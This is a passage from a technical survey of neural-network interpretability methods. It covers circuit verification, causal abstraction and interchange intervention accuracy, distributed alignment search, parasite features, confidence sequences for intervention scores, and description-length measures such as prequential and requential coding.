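The verification method of Hadad and colleagues removes one source of this instability. It can prove that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs, and that they still agree when the components outside the circuit are overwritten with any values those components could produce on a region of inputs. Of the circuits the researchers found by overwriting components with zeros or averages, only 33 to 63 per cent passed this second test, depending on the data set and the choice of value. All the circuits from the search with verification passed it.

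A single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never break a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the circuit has to pass both kinds of test, the overwriting values cover at least the region of inputs being tested, and any mixture of activations from different inputs counts as possible. The last requirement is demanding because a real network may never produce many of those mixtures.

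A guarantee can also make a circuit too large to explain much. On CIFAR-10, the circuits guaranteed to withstand overwriting contained 65.6 of the network's 72 filters on average, and each took about 90 minutes to find. On handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to vary five times as much increased the average circuit with guaranteed agreement from 16 to 29 of the network's 31 neurons. None of the circuits found by sampling maintained agreement throughout the larger region.

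The networks in these experiments had between 8 and 72 components. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and the largest network, which recognises traffic signs, has about 270,000. GPT-2 Small has more than 450 times as many parameters as the traffic-sign network.

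## Causal abstraction tested on a sample of interventions

Researchers can know which components of a network produce a behaviour without knowing what those components compute. Researchers who claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm usually rely on *causal abstraction*, a relation between a complicated system and a simpler description of it. The relation holds if changing a part of the network always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the algorithm.

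*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $a = x + y$ and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm outputs 6. If we replace $a$ with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activation that supposedly represents $a$ from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should also change the network's output to 12.

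Two tiny networks each output the sum of two hidden units. The first has $h_1 = x + y$ and $h_2 = z$, and the second has $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = y + z$. Both add correctly on every input, so testing their outputs without intervening can't distinguish them. Copying $h_1$ from a run with $x = 4$ and $y = 5$ into a run with $y = 2$ and $z = 3$ can, because the output is 9 + 3 = 12 in the first network and 4 + 5 = 9 in the second. In the second network, $h_1$ evidently doesn't represent $x + y$.

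To state the condition in general, let $\tau$ be a map that translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables. Let $N_I(x)$ be all the values in the network on input $x$ after an intervention $I$, and let $A_{\tau(I)}$ be the algorithm after the matching intervention. Then

$$\tau\big(N_I(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call an equation of this form the fundamental rule of abstraction and show that many published definitions are special cases of it. The usual "constructive" version also requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own set of network units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this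 requirement, the two systems can agree under every intervention without our knowing where in the network each variable is.

A full check would be very demanding:

- The equation has to hold for every intervention, including changes to several variables at once and values that no input produces.
- It has to hold for every variable in the algorithm, not just the output.
- If the explanation leaves out some of the network's units, those units must have no influence on the variables it includes.

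### Interchange intervention accuracy

In practice, researchers sample pairs of inputs. For each pair, they use activation patching to copy the activations that match a variable from a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$, and check whether the output is the one the algorithm gives after the same swap. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps that agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\text{swap}}(b_i, s_i) = A_{\text{swap}}(b_i, s_i)\,\big].$$

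The first tiny network has an IIA of 100 per cent. In the second, the swap gives the right answer only if $y$ is the same in both inputs, so the IIA on random pairs is 10 per cent. The 1,000 inputs form a million ordered pairs, so a computer could try every swap on these networks, but it could not do so for a language model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA on a version of GPT-2 trained to add three numbers, and compares hypotheses about which two the model has already added at each layer.

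IIA tests only part of each requirement in the list above. It covers only a sample of swaps, uses only activations that some input produces, and compares only outputs. For example, if the network outputs only whether the sum is even, a swap that leaves an internal total of 14 where the algorithm has 12 still counts as a success.

IIA also doesn't test units that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the first network has a third unit that also feeds into the output but stays at 0 for all numbers up to 9. Swaps between those inputs never change this unit, so IIA is still 100 per cent, even though the unit might become active on larger numbers and make the sum wrong.

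A single failed swap shows that the algorithm is not an exact abstraction, but even success on every possible swap doesn't prove that it is. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore a proxy for causal abstraction, and more computation doesn't make it an approximation.

### Searching for the variables

So far, each variable has matched whole units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example where this fails. A network computes the logical AND of two inputs that are 0 or 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

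$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Copying $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". If $h_1$ represented the first input, the output would be "true". But if we first rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every swap works.

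Their method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, $k$, that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with the same matrix.
3. Copy the first $k$ rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and finish the run.
4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to make the output match the algorithm's, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
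5. After training on many pairs, measure the IIA on new ones.

In one experiment, a small network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal, that is, whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a rotation with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm that computes the two inner equalities first. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because gradient descent might have missed a good rotation.

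### When the map can be anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any invertible map, every algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions. (The theorem covers only interventions with values that inputs can produce, which are the ones IIA samples.) The conditions are as follows:

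1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These are mild conditions for a large language model. The theorem holds because a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. Suppose the map gives each input of the adding network a two-part code, and each part is unique to that input. Replacing the first part of the code for (1, 2, 3) with the first part of the code for (4, 5, 6) gives a mixed code that no ordinary input has. The inverse map can therefore send the mixed code to any activation, including one that makes the network output 12. Doing this for every pair gives a perfect IIA,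 regardless of how the network actually adds.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. One of their tests used indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the previous section. The algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100 per cent for untrained Pythia language models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest can't do the task even after training. The largest begins to learn it at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of its training. Rotations had a nearly perfect IIA only once that model was fully trained.

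The experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that performs the task. They also leave researchers with what the paper calls the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A rotation may miss information that the network encodes non-linearly, while a powerful map can fit anything. There is no principled way to decide how powerful a map to allow between these extremes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the network represents the variable linearly.

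*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and its odd consequence that a network implements every algorithm for its task, in a minimal sense of "implement". The paper argues that a good *explanation* must also predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if a child really compares pairs by sameness, she should be able to do so with arrows as well as with smiling faces. A map can support such predictions only if it follows the way the system represents things, which is one argument for restricting researchers to simple maps.

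The lookup-table maps fail this test. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA on the test names was low. Generalisation to new inputs is therefore a sensible requirement, but it would not be enough if simple maps could also meet it when the model does not implement the algorithm.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) warned that copying activations along a single direction can produce an "interpretability illusion". Its toy network outputs its input $x$ unchanged. The three hidden units have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, so in ordinary runs it comes entirely from $h_3$. Copying the activation along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1),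 and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The direction therefore passes the test for representing $x$, even though $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is always 0 in ordinary runs.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested for illusions by removing the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checking whether the effect shrank. Wu and colleagues applied this test to $h_3$, which both sides consider genuine. The output after the swap fell from 5 to 1.8, so by this test the correct answer would also count as an illusion. They also noted that the directions in the original GPT-2 experiments had an IIA of at most 4.2 per cent in the layers at issue, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything.

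Their objection to the test is sound. But it doesn't make the halfway direction a good account of a network that never uses $h_2$.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown that the problem doesn't depend on directions that the network ignores. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and add one unit, $g$, with no outgoing connections. It is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if the subject is a woman. Let $n$ be the activation that controls the verb, which is singular if $n$ is negative and plural if it is positive, and suppose that $n = -1$ because all the subjects are singular. Now use the linear map

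$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g.$$

A sentence about a man has $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 0$. Copying $z_1 = 1$ from a sentence about a woman and translating back gives $n = z_1 + z_2 = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. Copying $z_1 = -1$ into the sentence about a woman gives $n = -1 - 2 = -3$, so the verb stays singular. These swaps make the model appear to follow the absurd rule that women take plural verbs, even though $g$ affects nothing. A pure rotation is weaker and could raise $n$ by at most 1 in this example, to the boundary at 0.

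The general method needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. The paper calls the result a *parasite feature* and proves that an invertible linear map can always link the two directions if the inputs are separated widely enough. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In the language model Pythia-1B, a rotation plus a linear map on two dimensions produced the absurd rule about women and verbs on held-out sentences.

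A second case is more worrying because its hypothesis, unlike that rule, was plausible. A published benchmark had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B represents whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly richer map found it. A successful swap from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They could also use the "carry" signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten. The deletion isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, but the network probably doesn't use those dimensions to carry the one.

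### Testing the measures on known explanations

These arguments all concern networks whose true algorithm is either trivial or unknown. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten nontrivial systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a MOS 6502 processor and a transformer compiled from a sorting program. For each system, they also created invalid explanations by corrupting the model, the explanation or the map between them. They then tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the valid explanations from the invalid ones.

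Some of the measures compare outputs on ordinary inputs. Others, including Shapley values, compare how sensitive the outputs are to each input. A third group tests whether the explanation's variables can be decoded from the system's internal state. Only measures based on interventions consistently separated valid explanations from invalid ones.

Even those differed a good deal in six further experiments, each with a fault designed to be hard to see. IIA detected two of the six faults. The researchers' own measure, the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE), detected all six. It is the average discrepancy between the two sides of the commuting condition,

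$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[D\big(A_{\tau(I)},\ \tau(N_I)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two sets of values. To estimate it, a program repeatedly picks some of the explanation's variables at random, sets them to random values, makes a matching change in the system and compares the results. Unlike IIA, this can include intermediate variables and values that no input produces. In some of the trials, the program also overwrites the parts that the explanation leaves out with random noise. If the explanation is right to omit them, nothing should change.

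Without the noise test, CAE missed two of the six faults. For one of them, taking more samples made no difference, because the fault was in a part that the other interventions never touched. However, the noise test can push a system into states that it never reaches by itself. In one experiment, this raised the error of the *valid* explanation and made the fault harder to detect. The same problem arises in the adding network with a silent third unit. Noise in that unit would change the sum, but this counts against the explanation only if an input that matters could activate the unit.

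For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from an invalid one, but rare faults take more interventions to detect. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of interventions, a researcher needs roughly $3/p$ random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, or about 3,000 trials if $p$ is one in a thousand. Méloux and colleagues confirmed on compiled transformers of increasing size that the number of trials grows in proportion to $1/p$.

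These results are the best evidence so far about which measures to trust, but the only transformers tested were compiled ones, and the researchers wrote every map by hand. CAE only evaluates the map it is given and, as the researchers acknowledge, a contrived map can pass.

### Sampling error

Suppose that a researcher has settled on a map and a measure. The reported score is still an average over a sample, usually with no margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it like an opinion poll. The quantity of interest is the average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of $n$ independent trials is within

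$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. For a margin of 0.01 either way at 95 per cent confidence, this requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.0002} \approx 18{,}400$$

trials. A margin of 0.05 requires only about 740.

The guarantee assumes that the researcher chose $n$ in advance. In practice, people check the score after 100 trials, and again after 500, and stop when it looks good. The average may look good by chance at any check, so the risk of stopping on a misleading score grows with each one. Someone who keeps checking for long enough will almost certainly see an ordinary 95 per cent interval that excludes the true value, and could stop and report it.

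Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) replaces the interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that have a 95 per cent probability of all containing the true value. A simple way to build one is to divide the 5 per cent chance of error among all possible looks at the data, giving the $n$th look a share of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$. The shares add up to 1, so the researcher can stop at any time. With this method, the margin after 18,400 trials is 0.025 instead of 0.01, and reaching 0.01 takes about 139,000.

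Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible, but a good explanation succeeds on nearly every trial, so its scores hardly vary. A second kind of confidence sequence makes use of this low variance and needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments. For circuits in GPT-2 Small, the margin after 2,000 trials was about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for the simple method.

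### The choice of interventions

A tiny margin of error doesn't make a score meaningful on its own, because the true average depends on which interventions the researcher samples. For example, the second adding network has $h_1 = x$, so the claim that $h_1$ represents $x + y$ is false. The claim's exact IIA is 10 per cent if the source is a random input. It is 67 per cent if the source differs from the base in one number, chosen at random, because the swap then fails only when that number is $y$. It is 100 per cent if the two inputs differ only in $x$.

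Asiaee found a similar effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits. He reduced one layer from 512 units to 128 or 256 by merging units, keeping those that varied most, or keeping a random selection. He then swapped each remaining unit's value between two images with a fixed probability, and recorded how often the reduced network and the original gave the same answer.

| Reduced network | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
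|---|---|---|
| 128 units, merged | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| 128 units, most variable | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| 256 units, merged | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| 256 units, most variable | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| 256 units, random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At the lower probability, a researcher could certify that every network in the table agrees with the original at least 90 per cent of the time, but at the higher probability none comes close. The order of the two methods also changes with 128 units. However, the difference between them in the last column is only 0.010, which is smaller than the margin of 0.046, so the data don't show which is better. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, and notes that CIF can't be used to determine whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

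### A high average and the worst case

Causal abstraction requires the high-level model and the network to agree under every intervention, which an average over a sample cannot establish. If 299 random swaps all succeed, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the IIA is above 99 per cent. But the remaining failures might all involve one kind of input, perhaps the kind the researcher was worried about. Some definitions of approximate abstraction therefore use the largest error instead of the average. Méloux and colleagues chose the average because it is easier to estimate. The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest error overall, and may be far below it.

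Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which an explanation holds. They connect two inputs if, for every variable, the results of swaps between them in both directions match the algorithm. In a set of inputs where every pair is connected, the explanation passes every swap.

GPT-2 Small was trained to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false with equal probability, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". DAS found a place in the seventh layer that seemed to represent the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. Swaps between two inputs nearly always worked when $o_1 \wedge o_2$ had the same value in both, but often failed when it differed. This pattern suggests that the place did not simply hold a noisy version of the answer.

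This is probably because this part of the network represents only $o_3$. The answer equals $o_3$ when $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false, and is "true" otherwise. A part that represented $o_3$ perfectly and nothing else would pass every swap within a group and half of those between groups, for an overall IIA of 13/16, or 0.81, which is close to the observed 0.78. The researchers recovered the rest of the formula by adding $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeating the procedure.

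Finding the largest fully connected set is NP-hard and closely related to the problem of mutually connected nodes in the first section. A few failed swaps can also break up an otherwise coherent group. In their experiments, Li and colleagues therefore accepted any set with more than 98 per cent of its pairs connected. A set of 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, so it could qualify with up to 9,989 failed pairs, enough for ten inputs to fail with every other input in the set.

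## Description length measured by explicit codes

One network may add three numbers using a short rule, and another using a memorised table of all 1,000 sums. Both are right on every input in the table, but only the rule can extend to larger numbers. Researchers would like to measure how simple a network's algorithm is without knowing the algorithm. One approach is to count the bits needed to write down what the network has learned.

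### The shortest program

The ideal quantity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string $x$ and then stops:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a machine that can run any program, and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$. For a neural network, $x$ can be the list of its weights. The complexity of the function the network computes is the length of the shortest program that computes that function.

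A string's complexity depends on the machine or, in practice, the programming language. A program written for one machine will run on another if an interpreter is placed before it, so any string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant $C$, which doesn't depend on the string. If $C$ is 10,000 bits, it hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but it could easily reverse the order of two strings at 3,000 and 5,000 bits. Changing machines can change the difference between two strings' complexities by at most $2C$, so if the difference is larger than that, the same string remains the more complex one.

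No algorithm computes $K$ exactly, because some programs never stop. As Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a search can still approach $K$ from above by running every program within a limit on time and memory, then raising the limit. The search is an approximation because its error eventually vanishes, but at any point its result is only an upper bound.

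Lower bounds on $K(x)$ are almost impossible to obtain. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any formal system of proof there is a constant $L$ such that the system can't prove $K(x) > L$ for any particular string $x$. Otherwise a program could search through all proofs until it found one that $K(x) > L$ for some $x$, then print that $x$. The program needs only about $\log_2 L$ bits to state $L$, plus a fixed number for the search, so for large $L$ it would be shorter than $L$ bits, contradicting the proof. Nearly all long strings have a complexity close to their own length, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

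Any working code gives an upper bound on the length of a file's shortest description, equal to the length of the coded message plus the length of the decoder. The first million decimal digits of $\pi$ fill about 415 kilobytes at $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per digit. A file compressor can't do noticeably better, because it relies on repeated strings and uneven frequencies, and these digits have no useful ones. But a program of a few hundred characters can compute the digits, so the compressor's bound is too high by a factor of roughly a thousand. For a million random digits, the compressor would return a file of the same size, and that bound would almost certainly be nearly exact. The compressed size doesn't distinguish the two cases, and no general procedure can do so for every file.

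### Two-part and prequential codes

The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, says that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of model and data together. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of inputs $x$, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels $y$. With a *two-part code*, she first sends the parameters $\theta$ of a model and then the labels, spending $-\log_2 p$ bits on a label to which the model gives probability $p$. The total is

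$$\min_\theta \big\{ L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(y \mid x) \big\},$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the code length of the parameters and $Q_\theta$ is the model's prediction. For neural networks, the first term is the problem. A network with 100 million parameters takes 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits each, and 400 million even if Alice rounds them to 4 bits each, however little the network has learned.

A *prequential code* avoids sending the parameters. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on every detail of the training. Then they repeat three steps:

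1. Alice encodes the next label using her network's current prediction and sends it.
2. Bob's network makes the same prediction, so he can decode the label.
3. Both train their networks on that label in exactly the same way.

Bob ends up with all the labels and the trained network. A researcher who only wants the code length doesn't have to send anything, because the code length is the sum of the network's losses on each label, measured just before it trains on that label.

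Suppose five labels take 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 bits. The first takes a whole bit because the untrained network gives it a probability of 1/2. The total is 2.6 bits. If the final network gives each of the five labels a probability of 0.84, it would spend 0.25 bits on each, or 1.25 in all. The difference is the *prequential regret*:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \hat{L} = 2.6 - 1.25 = 1.35 \text{ bits}.$$

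On a plot of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and the final loss. It might be read as the complexity of the network. Alice used 2.6 bits to send Bob both the labels and the network. The labels alone would have taken 1.25 bits, so the other 1.35 seem to have been used to send the network.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed that prequential codes compress labels well even for networks with very many parameters. Variational codes, which refine the two-part code by sending each parameter only as precisely as necessary, compressed them much less well.

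Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new examples instead of its loss on the training labels. If its loss is 0.3 bits per new label, the result is $2.6 - 5 \times 0.3 = 1.1$ bits. The choice matters most for memorisation. A network that predicts each of 1,000 new coin flips at 50–50 and then memorises them all has a regret of 1,000 bits, because its final loss on those flips is zero. Its excess description length is at most zero, because its loss on new flips still averages at least one bit per flip.

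Their motive is safety. Fine-tuning may bring out a capability that a model already has or teach it a new one, and the two can look the same in a test of accuracy. Someone with little data and computing power might be able to bring out an existing dangerous capability, whereas teaching a new one would take more information. Anyone can calculate excess description length from training logs and a test set. It depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples, and it becomes negative if training makes predictions on new examples worse. It is a quantity in its own right, and is a proxy only when someone interprets it as the model's complexity.

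### Subtracting one upper bound from another

The argument that the regret measures the network's complexity relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. For data $Z$ and a trained network $P$,

$$K(P) \approx K(Z, P) - K(Z \mid P),$$

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given the network. The prequential code length is an upper bound on the first term on the right, and the final network's code length for the data is an upper bound on the second. But the difference between two upper bounds can err in either direction. Suppose the true values are 100 and 40 bits, so that the network's complexity is 60. Bounds of 110 and 90 give an estimate of 20, while bounds of 150 and 50 give 100. Unequal errors do the damage, as they did when upper bounds reversed the ranking of two circuits.

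Finzi and colleagues concede this point about their own estimate of *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big]$$

among all programs that can generate and evaluate data like $X$ within a time limit. Epiplexity is the first term at this minimum, the length of $P^*$. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is the part that remains unpredictable. Random bits have a high entropy and almost no epiplexity. So does the output of a secure random-number generator with a secret seed, although its Kolmogorov complexity is low, because no fast program can find the pattern.

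Their experiments trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule. The models had to predict the state of a row after 48 updates. Rule 15 was easy to learn and had little of either quantity, while rule 30 looked random. Rule 54 had high epiplexity because the loss kept falling slowly during training.

The paper on epiplexity uses the prequential subtraction to estimate it from an ordinary training run. Besides the problem with the two bounds, the paper notes that the theorem above doesn't hold for programs with a time limit. It recommends the method for rough rankings of data sets, and a second method, requential coding, when accuracy matters. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones, though the two correlated well, especially among similar data sets.

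### A code for the network alone

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the subtraction by encoding a training run on artificial data. Alice and Bob share a random seed, so both can generate the same list of random samples from a student network. Alice uses a teacher network, which Bob doesn't need, to choose one of these samples by a rule that makes it a typical sample from the teacher. She sends the sample's number in the list, Bob regenerates the sample, and both train their copies of the student on it. If $Q_t$ is the teacher and $P_t$ the student at step $t$, the message takes slightly more than $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$ bits on average. It takes almost no bits when the teacher and student agree, however unpredictable the data are.

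The total length of these messages, plus the fixed length of a description of the training set-up, is an upper bound on the student's complexity. For language and image models with 100 million parameters, the message length per token was between a tenth and a hundredth of the prequential code length per token. The full prequential code was longer than the list of 32-bit parameters, so it gave no useful bound on the model's complexity.

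The code describes the student, and the teacher may be more complex. Calculating the code's length also requires running the teacher and student through training, whereas measures of complexity based on the shape of the loss surface start from the trained weights. Finally, requential coding doesn't solve the problem of searching for the best program, which the definition of epiplexity requires. Suppose the best program uses 100 bits in total, 60 for the model and 40 for the data, and a researcher finds one that uses 110, with 30 for the model and 80 for the data. The 110 bits are a correct upper bound on the smallest total, but the 30 bits for the model are only half the true epiplexity.

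For some purposes an upper bound is all one needs. Suppose a code, chosen before anyone sees the data, describes a classifier in $L$ bits, and the classifier was trained on $n$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 bits, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 5.9 percentage points. If an undiscovered 1,000-bit description exists, the guarantee could have been 1.9 points, but the weaker one is still true. Qiu and colleagues used a version of this argument for language models with up to billions of parameters. Their guarantees were better than the previous best, which relied on rounding the parameters to 4 bits.

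### What the prequential regret bounds

The regret does bound one kind of description length, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Imagine repeating a deterministic training run many times with the same inputs $X$, but drawing new labels each time from their true distribution. The final parameters $\theta$ will vary with the labels, and $T(\theta \mid X)$ is the resulting distribution. The theorem states that

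$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 T(\theta \mid X)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average number of bits needed to tell someone the outcome of training if they already know the inputs and the probability of every outcome. If training also involves chance, the theorem still holds when the right-hand side is replaced by the information that the parameters carry about the labels.

Yang and colleagues assume that the regret is never negative and that

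$$Q_\theta(Y \mid X) \ge T(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

In words, the final network must give the training labels $Y$ at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would if it knew the inputs, the final parameters and how the training worked. They argue that this usually holds when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same parameters. The second condition seems doubtful for weights stored at full precision, since changing one label will usually change the weights at least slightly, and the observer could then identify the labels with certainty. Even so, their proof implies that the bound can fail by at most $\hat{L}$ bits, which is little for a network that nearly fits its data. In the five-label example, $\hat{L}$ is 1.25 bits, almost as much as the regret, so the theorem would guarantee very little.

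The larger limitation is the kind of description length the theorem uses. If the inputs fully determine the labels, training has only one possible outcome, so the right-hand side is zero however complicated the network is. The theorem therefore doesn't bound Kolmogorov complexity, and it doesn't fix the problem with the subtraction.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the regret correlates with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples. Across 540 training runs on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the data. Across 99 runs on CIFAR-100, the correlation with regret was above 0.9. Three of these runs had a negative regret, which can't bound any description length. Their networks were small and heavily constrained, and fit less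 than a quarter of their training data.

These correlations are useful to someone who has no test set, but they are weak evidence that the regret measures complexity. Each block of labels is encoded by a network that was not trained on it, so the regret per example is an average loss on new examples minus the loss on training examples. This is the generalisation gap, except that the earlier networks were trained on less data.

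### Short descriptions that training misses

A two-part code could be nearly as short as the shortest program if it encoded the parameters well enough. Shaw and colleagues prove that such codes, which they call *asymptotically optimal*, exist for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. As the number of layers and the length of the input grow, the minimum total length under these codes approaches the best that any two-part code can achieve, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

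The proof sets most of the weights so that the Transformer acts as an interpreter, and stores a program in adjustable values placed before the input. A program of $|z|$ bits then adds $|z|$ bits to the description, and the interpreter adds a constant. Shaw and colleagues also construct a smooth version of the description length that ordinary training methods can try to minimise. In this version, weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few values.

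They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

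Training from random weights found a description more than 3,000 times longer than one the researchers already knew. As in the example of $\pi$, a short description existed but the method did not find it, this time with gradient descent in place of the file compressor. The solution that works on longer strings scored better on the objective, so the failure lies in the search. In a smaller network with the same problem, the values around which the weights could cluster had merged into one, which may be part of the cause. Most tasks have no hand-built solution to compare with, and without one, a result of 2.8 million bits would not reveal that a much shorter description exists.

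### Predicting which feature a network will use

Trained networks tend to prefer simple functions, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it by supposing that a network behaves like a two-part code. Given $N$ examples, it picks the rule with the lowest value of

$$L(p) + N\,\ell(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the rule $p$ and $\ell(p)$ is its average loss per example. Suppose a rule based on colour costs 100 bits and loses 0.8 bits per example, while one based on shape costs 1,000 bits and loses 0.2. The shape rule becomes the cheaper one after $900/0.6 = 1{,}500$ examples.

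The experiments used coloured images of handwritten digits, and the network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or more. In one set-up, colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and networks switched from colour to shape as the data grew. In another, the meaning of the colours differed between two groups of images, and a watermark showed which group an image belonged to. Networks relied on shape at first and later on the watermarks, which they had to memorise. Here more data made them less robust, since the watermarks would not help on images from a new source. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed data set sizes at which networks switched clues had a correlation of 0.976.

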